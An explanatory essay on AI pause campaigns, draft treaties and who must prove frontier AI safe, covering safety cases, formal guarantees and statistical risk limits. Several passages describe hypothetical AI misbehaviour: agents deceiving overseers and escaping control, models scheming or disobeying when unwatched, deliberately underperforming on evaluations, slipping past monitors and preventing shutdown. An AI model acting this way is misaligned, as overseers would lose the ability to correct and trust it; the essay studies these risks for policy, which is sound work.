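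Others suspected the signatories' motives. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause mainly targeted OpenAI, since GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, and would let its rivals catch up, including companies where some of the signatories worked. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but conceded that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These replies suggest that a pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up would also have been too short for the governance work.

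### Whether 2023 was too early

A further objection is that nobody could have used the time well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger systems. He compares such research to trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he now favours slowing development, though not halting it.

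Amodei runs a company that the letter would have restricted, but his point should be judged on its merits. It is strongest against the letter's hopes for technical research, although researchers already had some material to study in 2023. The institute had cited OpenAI's own report that testers could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. His point is weaker against the letter's calls for regulators, auditors, liability rules and a way to track large amounts of computing power, because studying these did not require a more capable model. But governments could have begun work on them without a pause, so they were a weak reason to stop training.

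Amodei reasons that the best time to slow down is when models are advanced enough to learn from but cannot yet do irreversible damage. This assumes that people will recognise that period while they are in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already warned in 2023 that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one "without noticing".

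### Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on the day the letter became public that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions at the time, everyone on Earth would die. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a system that did not care would use the material of the world, including human bodies, for its own purposes. He thought people would lose any conflict with such a system and, because nobody would survive, could not learn from the failure and try again as engineers usually do.

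He therefore wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI), track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that they would lower as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it from the air.

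Some readers took this as a proposal for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He accepted that most agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that his plan would be extraordinary. One precedent he had in mind was Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

Yudkowsky's article set no condition for ending the moratorium, and he did not propose a safety test or a judge. He mentioned the need for precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He also suggested that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could take at least half the 60-odd years that researchers had needed to reach the AI of 2023. MIRI did not publish a draft agreement with more of these mechanisms until 2025.

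Yudkowsky's plan follows fairly directly from his premise that superhuman AI is almost certain to kill everyone. If that is true, a risk of war may be worth taking to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance at a few per cent has a much harder choice, because the plan could start a war between nuclear powers and would delay whatever good the technology might do. Yudkowsky welcomed debate about this and wrote that he had been frank about the use of force so that people could debate it honestly. Since 2023, developers have trained models far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe on this scale, but that does not settle the matter because his forecast was about superhuman systems.

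### PauseAI and its two conditions

PauseAI, a small organisation that started in 2023, campaigns for a pause with no time limit. In 2026 it reported that it had spent $600,000 since it began and had an organised presence in more than 15 countries. In February 2026, around 500 people marched in London to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety.

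PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sums up the group's demand as a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The February 2025 version of its full proposal calls for a treaty that allows training of general AI systems only "if their safety can be guaranteed". This is a stricter condition, since surgeons know how to remove an appendix safely but do not guarantee that every patient will survive. The proposal does not explain whether a guarantee means a mathematical proof, a very low probability of harm or something looser.

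The proposal counts a system as general if it meets any one of three criteria:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.
- Its developer expects it to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

The last figure is roughly GPT-4's score, and the 2024 version referred to GPT-4's capabilities instead. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would approve both training runs and deployments. PauseAI does not say who must supply the guarantee. Since developers would need the agency's permission, the burden would presumably fall on them, as it does on drug companies.

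Before release, independent testers would also have to try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities and find none. PauseAI warns that such tests are not enough by themselves, but it does not say what other evidence the agency should demand. A pause that campaigners describe as temporary could become permanent. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that if controlling such systems turns out to be impossible, "we should never allow training of such systems".

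In the April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI treats democratic control as a separate condition from safety. A "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, if it objected to the system's values or to the instructions the system would receive. The campaigner Holly Elmore sees the United Nations as one possible overseer and argues that even a treaty between the United States and China would represent the world's people better than the present race does. However, governments do not always speak for their citizens, and a large group of them could block a system for reasons of trade or ideology. People who think a safe superintelligence could cure diseases would consider that delay a serious harm. PauseAI answers that a superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control.

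### Stop AI and a permanent ban

Stop AI, a civil disobedience group, rejects any exit condition. It wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, and in a shorter statement it also demands the closure of OpenAI. It argues that nobody should build such a system without "proof that it will stay safe forever", and that no experiment could provide this proof. The second claim is true of everything, since no finite number of tests can rule out a later failure, but Stop AI considers AI different because the failure could be human extinction. Stop AI does not address formal guarantees, which do not rest on experiment alone.

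The group has also tried to make sure that officials would not change their minds. It wants a new American agency whose members must have technical expertise, no financial interest in AI and, "most importantly", a belief that controlling a superhuman system is impossible, so a developer with a good safety argument would have nobody to bring it to. Supporters might say that a permanent prohibition needs this protection against industry pressure, but it would also keep the ban in place if its factual basis turned out to be wrong.

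In practice the ban would reach far beyond superhuman AI. Stop AI wants governments to destroy all general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, which would include almost every leading chatbot, and to lower the compute cap from 10^25 FLOP to 10^12 as a precaution. It describes the lower figure as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs. But Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while a training cap limits the total number of operations. A machine as fast as Watson would reach the cap in about an eightieth of a second. The cap would therefore rule out nearly all useful neural networks, although Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialised tools.

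### The demands of 2026

Newer campaigns have brought in people with other complaints about AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", in partnership with groups including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The slogan leaves open what would end the freeze. A union worried about jobs and a researcher worried about extinction can both support it, but evidence that a model was safe might satisfy only the researcher.

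WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition from August, is unusually clear about who must prove safety to whom. It asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until companies "can prove to independent evaluators" that their systems are safe. But it also calls for work on a pause that would last "until a global treaty is drafted". The two conditions could be met at different times, because diplomats might finish drafting a treaty before any company had proved its systems safe.

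| Source | Short demand | What someone must show | By whom, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Pause "for at least 6 months" | That shared protocols make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Laboratories and independent experts, overseen by outside experts whom the letter does not name |
| PauseAI | Halt "until we know how to do it safely" | That safety "can be guaranteed" | Presumably the developer, to an international agency |
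| Stop AI | A permanent ban | Permanent safety, which the group considers impossible to prove | Nobody |
| WeMove Europe | Pause "until we know how to keep people safe" | That the systems are safe | Companies, to independent evaluators |

Somebody has to enforce a halt until its condition is met, and campaigners increasingly demand this of the two leading AI powers. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the French group Pause IA planned to march from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November and call for an international treaty. A week later, *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) described an exchange in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

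One answer to Hodak is to monitor hardware instead of people. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that governments can stop AI if they target chips, and the highly centralised chip supply chain would help. But PauseAI itself expects training to become so cheap that people might build a superintelligence on consumer hardware. For that situation, it suggests considering limits on faster chips and on the publication of new algorithms. Hodak's objection would then be harder to answer, so a halt that depends on chips may become more intrusive the longer it lasts.

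## Who bears the burden of proof, as argued from 2023

Most of the 2023 campaigners assumed that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety, and researchers soon gave reasons why. When evidence is weak, the burden of proof decides the outcome, so putting it on developers has a drawback as well as a benefit.

Suppose companies want to release 100 models, ten of which are dangerous (the numbers are invented). Investigators can tell whether a model is dangerous in only 40 cases, 36 of them safe and four dangerous. The other 60 include 54 safe models and six dangerous ones, but nobody can tell them apart. If regulators have to prove danger, all 60 are released and the public is exposed to the six dangerous models. If developers have to prove safety, all 60 are blocked and the public loses the use of the 54 safe ones. Assigning the burden of proof means choosing between these two mistakes,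 and only better evidence can reduce both.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper with 25 authors that *Science* published in 2024. They point out that a model that fails a task in laboratory testing may manage it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They conclude that nobody can treat coming frontier models as "safe unless proven unsafe". They also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to assess such models, whereas developers already know their own systems well.

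Officials who cannot test a model may also be unable to tell a sound safety argument from one that is only persuasive. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have governments set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors, and hold developers liable if their safety claims later prove false. Auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of development. The plan keeps a halt in reserve: governments should be ready to stop development if worrying capabilities appear, until adequate protections exist. The plan might win over people who expect AI to advance slowly, since developers of modest systems would find safety easier to demonstrate.

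Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, worked out what developers would have to show. They use "affirmative safety" to mean positive evidence that risks are below an acceptable level, which is more than an absence of evidence of danger. A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each. Their illustrative figures include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could offer four kinds of evidence:

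- Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice gives feedback to train a model, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice.
- Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside a model. Testers might hand developers 100 models that behave identically, some of which would disobey if they thought nobody was watching, and see whether the developers can pick those out by examining the models' internal workings.
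- Developmental evidence concerns how developers built the model, ideally by a method that comes with mathematical guarantees.
- Operational evidence concerns the company, including its protection against theft, its safety culture and its plans for emergencies.

In 2024 much of this evidence did not exist. Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on models' internal workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Their thresholds also lack a time period, although 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. The deepest difficulty is that a developer with excellent results of all four kinds would still have no accepted way to turn them into a probability.

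### How developers build a safety case

Developers can try to bridge that gap with a safety case, in which they explain why their evidence is sufficient. Buhl and colleagues trace the method to industries such as energy and transport. After accidents there between the 1960s and the 1980s, people began to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is not. A skeleton for a chatbot, adapted from their sketch, might look like this:

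- Scope: The company offers the model online to anyone with a free account, and monitors its use. It must write a new case if it gives the model further training above 10 per cent of the original compute, or if better tools and prompting improve the model by more than a year's expected progress.
- Objective: The model does not create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
- Claim 1: The company has identified the ways in which such a model could cause a catastrophe. The evidence is a risk report that outsiders have checked.
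- Claim 2: A model without certain abilities could not cause any of these catastrophes. The evidence is a consultation with experts.
- Claim 3: This model lacks those abilities. The evidence is the company's test results and a report by outside testers.
- Claim 4: The model will still lack them when users have better tools. The evidence is a forecast from past trends.

A reviewer checks whether the four claims, if true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence supports each one. She might rerun some of the tests. Because the argument fails if any claim fails, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each claim can be only about 81 per cent sure of all four, assuming the claims are independent (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the remaining 19 per cent is not the probability of disaster. But an argument this uncertain could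 not show that a risk is below one in a million.

The outlined safety case relies on an "inability" argument, which works only while the model is too weak to do great harm. Once the model is capable of great harm, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards would contain it, that it can be trusted not to use its abilities for harm, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods existed for supporting such arguments.

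Good review is as important as good evidence. Buhl and colleagues want separate teams to write and review the safety case, and suggest that a regulator might ask outsiders for a "risk case" against it. They warn that errors and confirmation bias can undermine a safety case if the reviewer is weak, and cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

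### Practice in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have produced sketches and templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work uses the term without following much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design, change the design in response to what they find, and update the case until they retire the system. AI developers and researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and tend to argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong, an argument nobody would accept for an aircraft engine. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision. They also object to risk cases, which British defence authorities considered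 and rejected.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier AI developers do not supply safety cases that customers building on their models could use as part of their own. They tested their method on an imagined robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The nearest thing to a suitable document was a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

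Companies are also in a hurry, and AI can now produce safety documents that read well even if nobody at the company understands them. Barrett and colleagues therefore want whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

### Agents that no test can clear

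Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) think that developers of AI agents that plan over long periods could never meet the burden of proof by testing. Their main example in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* is an agent that learns to act in whatever way earns it the most reward. If people can interrupt the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control.

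If a test gives such an agent no real chance to escape, good behaviour proves little, because the agent may be waiting for a better opportunity. But a test that does give it a real chance could itself cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments need rules for systems "that cannot be safely tested". They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would tightly control the resources needed to build them.

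This conclusion depends on two claims, that capable agents would have such an incentive and that they could hide it. If researchers learned to read an agent's aims from its internal workings, the second claim would weaken and the ban would lose much of its justification. It is also hard to say where the ban should begin. A model that only answers questions is not a long-term planner, but developers can turn it into an agent by adding software, as people quickly did with GPT-4. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adds that training compute is a poor guide to the danger, because much of an agent's ability comes from computation while it is running. Osogami would regulate agents by how much they do without human involvement.

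### The break-even probability

Someone who does not insist on zero risk needs to decide how much is worth taking. Let B be the benefit of going ahead if the system is safe, L the loss if it is not, and p the probability of disaster. The expected gain from going ahead is

*(1 − p) × B − p × L*

which is positive only if

*p < B / (B + L)*

If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even probability of disaster is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the loss would be ten times the benefit, it is about 9 per cent. Two people who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about whether to proceed if they differ on how large the loss would be relative to the benefit.

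The formula also suggests why developers should not set the threshold themselves. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many other people a disaster hurts. If the company stood to lose ten times what it could gain, but society stood to lose 1,000 times what society could gain, the company would accept a risk about 90 times as high as society would.

But the formula compares going ahead only with never going ahead. Suppose that p is 0.05 per cent, half the break-even figure, and L is still 1,000 B. Going ahead now has an expected value of about 0.5 B. Now suppose that a year's delay would cost 5 per cent of the benefit, and that a year of research would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. Waiting would then be worth about 0.95 B, nearly twice as much, because the developer could cancel a dangerous system. If c is the share of the benefit lost by waiting, it is better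 to go ahead at once only if

*p < cB / (cB + L)*

With c at 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.005 per cent, 20 times stricter than before. If the year of research had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting a dangerous system, the limit would be about 0.05 per cent. If nobody learned anything from the research, waiting would waste 5 per cent of the benefit. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on what people would learn during it.

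The formula also omits considerations that favour going ahead. It gives a value of zero to not building the system, but a less careful rival might build it instead, or people might die of diseases that it could have cured. The formula also works poorly with unlimited losses. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero, but then any halt that slightly raised the chance of a war that caused extinction would be unacceptable too. And all these calculations need a value for p, which experts disagree about.

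### Objections to the burden on developers

A common complaint is that nobody can prove a negative, so a law that demanded certainty would amount to a permanent ban. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by asking only that developers keep risks "within acceptable limits". The complaint still applies when the limit is tiny and the methods are immature, since developers may then be no more able to meet the limit than to offer certainty. Supporters of a halt would reply that this is a good reason not to build the system yet.

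Critics also argue that precaution ignores the benefits people forgo. In the example of the 100 models, the 54 safe ones might have included a system that helped find a cure, and officials would never learn which patients it could have saved. The public blames regulators for disasters far more often than for delays, so regulators tend to be too strict. Advocates of caution point out that a delayed benefit can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. This is true for humanity as a whole, but the benefit would arrive too late for the people who die during the delay.

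A third objection is that safety is not a property of a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in email filters. On this view, a developer cannot prove that its model is safe, because the harm depends on what other people do with it.

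This argument is strong for everyday misuse but weaker for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, and for misuse that nobody downstream could stop in time. A safety case also has to specify how people will use the system, so it already takes some account of context. But Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every use of a general-purpose model individually, and that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead.

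### How far formal proof can reach

A mathematical proof can establish a negative, because it covers cases that nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems with guarantees of this kind. Critics of the proposal doubt that such proofs can rule out the harms people fear most. Engineers used formal methods to search exhaustively for design errors in part of the landing computer for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. That did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a chip would not fail on the way. Anyone relying on a proof must also know that it describes the system in use, which customers of an online chatbot cannot check.

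Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce a dangerous virus would seem to require a model of what every possible virus does in the human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Hatfield-Dodds and another critic, Andrew Dickson, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model of the world can make cautious predictions instead of exact ones. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, scientists might be able to show that a virus is harmless without simulating a whole body. They could check whether any of its proteins would let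 it enter a human cell, and if none would, the virus could not infect anyone. Ammann acknowledges that a full defence of this kind is beyond current abilities, and that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested something easier to prove in the discussion that followed. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine refuses everything else. This keeps the mathematics manageable because the board makes the judgement about harm. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, as Omohundro expected, but the board would still have to judge which sequences could cause harm.

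Ammann had recommended monitoring a system in use and switching to a safe backup if it departed from the model. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A more charitable reading is that the guarantee covers only what the model covers, and monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why it matters.

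Ammann concedes part of this. She thinks the method suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what would be safe. She proposes containing more powerful AI. It would have no direct contact with the world, and a separate checker would let through only proposals that came with a valid proof. If a law accepted only formal guarantees, a frontier model might therefore be allowed to help run a power grid long before it was allowed to talk freely to the public.

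## Draft treaties with numerical thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, several campaigners and researchers wrote treaty proposals with numerical safety requirements. Two of them have opposite defaults. In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban large training runs until an international agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. A year later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let development continue until public institutes found the risk unacceptable.

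### The compute-cap treaty

Miotti and Wasil took some of their principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In Article II they set two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP of training compute, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, both civilian and military.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, probabilistic risk assessment and outside audits.

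The cap, 10^24 FLOP, is lower than the thresholds in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025), and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Because the ban covers possession and use, it would also reach models already on the market. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need, which matters because better algorithms make any compute limit less effective.

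States would have to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall over time. Under Article VI, an international agency would adjust both thresholds. But the states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, and the draft has no voting rule for the yearly conference, so governments would have no agreed procedure for changing the cap until the agency existed.

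The agency could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" appears to mean the agency itself, which would also do research on powerful systems. A company with a good safety argument would have no way to apply, and the agency would be judging its own work. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

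The preamble sets a broader condition, that human-level AI should come only once the international community is "confident that such technologies can be controlled" and the necessary governance is in place. A preamble guides the interpretation of a treaty but does not normally create duties, and the agency's test in Article VI leaves governance out. The agency's power to lift the moratorium also applies only to the compute threshold. Read literally, the treaty's separate ban on human-level AI would remain even after the agency found that it could build such systems safely.

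The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had an AI industry. Any member could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Six months is long enough for a large training run, so a government that suspected a rival of cheating might not wait for inspectors to find out.

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with no condition for lifting the ban. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention that would prohibit AI of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available.

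### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed an alternative treaty in TIME in November 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt "any potentially unsafe training" within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Barten considered all AI in 2024 far below that level, so the treaty would not have stopped any training at first. Narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling would remain unrestricted.

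The compute cap blocks a large model that nobody understands, while Barten's treaty allows it as long as nobody has found it too dangerous. Near the danger level, however, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. A laboratory could still build more general AI if it could "demonstrate to a regulator" that the model's risk of causing loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

The 2025 paper explains how the treaty would work:

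1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, choose a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. The paper does not propose a figure.
2. Public evaluators with access to the inner workings of any model above the threshold test it at intervals during its development. Accredited private auditors check the company's security and risk management.
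3. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer works must ensure that development pauses.

There is no exemption for an international laboratory, and the rules would ideally cover military models too.

Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about what happens when the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. Barten leaned towards the stricter reading in a Metacast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). He said that states would pause dangerous training runs if AI came too close to a major threat and nobody had conclusively solved alignment,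 the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

The institutes might also struggle to reach a verdict. Britain's had already said that its evaluations could not act as a "certification" that a system was safe. China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work. An institute might be unable to examine sensitive models built abroad and have to accept its foreign counterparts' results, which would be hard for the United States and China to do.

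A reader made a similar complaint about *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024), which Barten posted under the name Otto. The reader objected that the article's original title promised a solution, but the article left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title on the forum and agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause".

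One approach is to design tests that would convince a sceptic of danger. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, gives the hypothetical example of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Such a trial would suit a treaty under which institutes have to find the danger. It would be less useful to a laboratory trying to show that its risk was below 0.002 per cent, because one group of novices might fail where another would succeed.

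### What the 0.002 per cent limit would allow

Barten described 0.002 per cent a year, or one event in 50,000 years, as "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors". But the American benchmark for core damage is one event in 10,000 years, a rate five times as high. Scholefield and colleagues cite that benchmark instead. The lower figure matches a 2008 industry estimate of how safe American reactors were, but that estimate was not a limit the reactors had to meet.

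The historical record was worse than either number. By one count, 11 reactors worldwide suffered serious core damage in about 14,400 reactor-years up to 2011, or one per roughly 1,300 reactor-years. The count includes early designs, and five of the accidents were mild enough that operators repaired and restarted the reactor. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a calculated risk as a measured one.

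The reactor benchmark also applies to a single plant, whereas loss of control of AI could affect everyone. If it killed all eight billion people, a yearly chance of 0.002 per cent would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year.

Barten applied his limit to each model, so the total risk would grow with the number of models. Suppose that 50 models were in use, each exactly at the limit and each failing independently. The chance of at least one loss of control in a century would be

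*1 − (1 − 0.00002)^(50 × 100) ≈ 0.095*

or nearly 10 per cent. In the Metacast interview, Barten cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts the existential risk from AI at roughly one in ten over the next hundred years, and called it probably realistic. Fifty models that complied with the treaty could therefore produce about as much risk as the estimate that worried him. To prevent this, states would need a limit on the combined risk and a way to divide it among developers.

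### The rule of three

A laboratory might try to meet the limit by pointing to a clean record. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For Barten's limit it gives

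*n ≈ 3 / 0.00002 = 150,000 system-years*

A single copy of a model would have to run for 150,000 years without a failure to pass, but a million copies would need only about 55 days, so a popular model might seem to pass soon after its release. Even if the trials were independent, a model whose true risk was exactly at the limit would pass one time in 20.

The number of trials required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious formula that does not account for failures being rare. With 95 per cent confidence and no failures, this formula would require ln(20) / (2 × 0.00002²), or about 3.7 billion trials. The paper acknowledges that such caution could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. A treaty would therefore have to specify the statistical method as well as the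 limit.

Ordinary safety tests are far too small for this purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that testers need 299 roughly independent prompts without a harmful result to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent at the same level of confidence. AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, is large enough for that, but Barten's limit is 500 times lower and applies to failures per year rather than per prompt.

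### Why AI trials are not independent

The rule of three works for drugs because patients differ, so one patient's reaction reveals little about the next. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of similarity with the formula

*effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

where r is the correlation between trials. With 150,000 copies running for a year and an r of only 0.01 (an invented figure), the effective number of trials is about 100. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the risk at 3 per cent instead of 0.002 per cent.

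The correlation could be much higher for loss of control. A model that would resist human control only when it had a good chance of success might behave well for years, and then every copy might fail in the same week. An old version's record is also weak evidence about an updated one. If loss of control would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record would find no such failures, whether the risk had been high or low.

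Published test results cannot go directly into the formula either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results at or near zero from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, and Google's Gemini had between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these figures is a count of independent trials. A report of "0%" that omits the number of trials does not establish that there were no failures, because the developer may have rounded it down.

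### Estimating the risk from its parts

A laboratory could instead estimate the chance of each step that leads to loss of control, as nuclear engineers do for core damage. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance per year of trying to escape human control, that monitoring misses 5 per cent of such attempts, and that people then fail to shut the model down 4 per cent of the time (all invented figures). The yearly risk is

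*0.01 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00002*

which is exactly Barten's limit. By the rule of three, the laboratory could support these figures with 300 system-years without an attempt, 60 staged attempts that the monitors all caught, and 75 successful shutdown drills. That is far more practical than 150,000 system-years, although confidence that all three figures hold would be only about 86 per cent (0.95^3).

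Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one still holds after the previous step has gone wrong. A model clever enough to get past the monitors might also be able to prevent a shutdown. If every attempt that got past the monitors also prevented the shutdown, the risk would be 0.05 per cent, 25 times the limit. The quality of staged attempts also depends on the skill of the people or systems that stage them, and the 300 system-years would again come from similar copies.

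Other evidence could strengthen particular steps in the argument. Tests might show that a model lacks an ability it would need to escape, or a formal proof might establish that the software around it blocks certain actions. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes ask for a safety case that combines such evidence. A regulator who applied the 0.002 per cent limit today would therefore have to judge the quality of an argument, because no measurement is precise enough to settle the question.

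### Whether the trigger would come too late

Critics of conditional pauses object that evidence of danger may arrive too late to act on. A model could escape during training or testing, before any institute had judged it. It could also underperform on purpose so that the institutes judged it harmless. Even if they judged it correctly, the world would still be close to having a dangerous model, and somebody could get there with a better algorithm or further work on a released model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, instead calls for a treaty that bans large-scale training, partly to give people time to learn how to develop AI safely.

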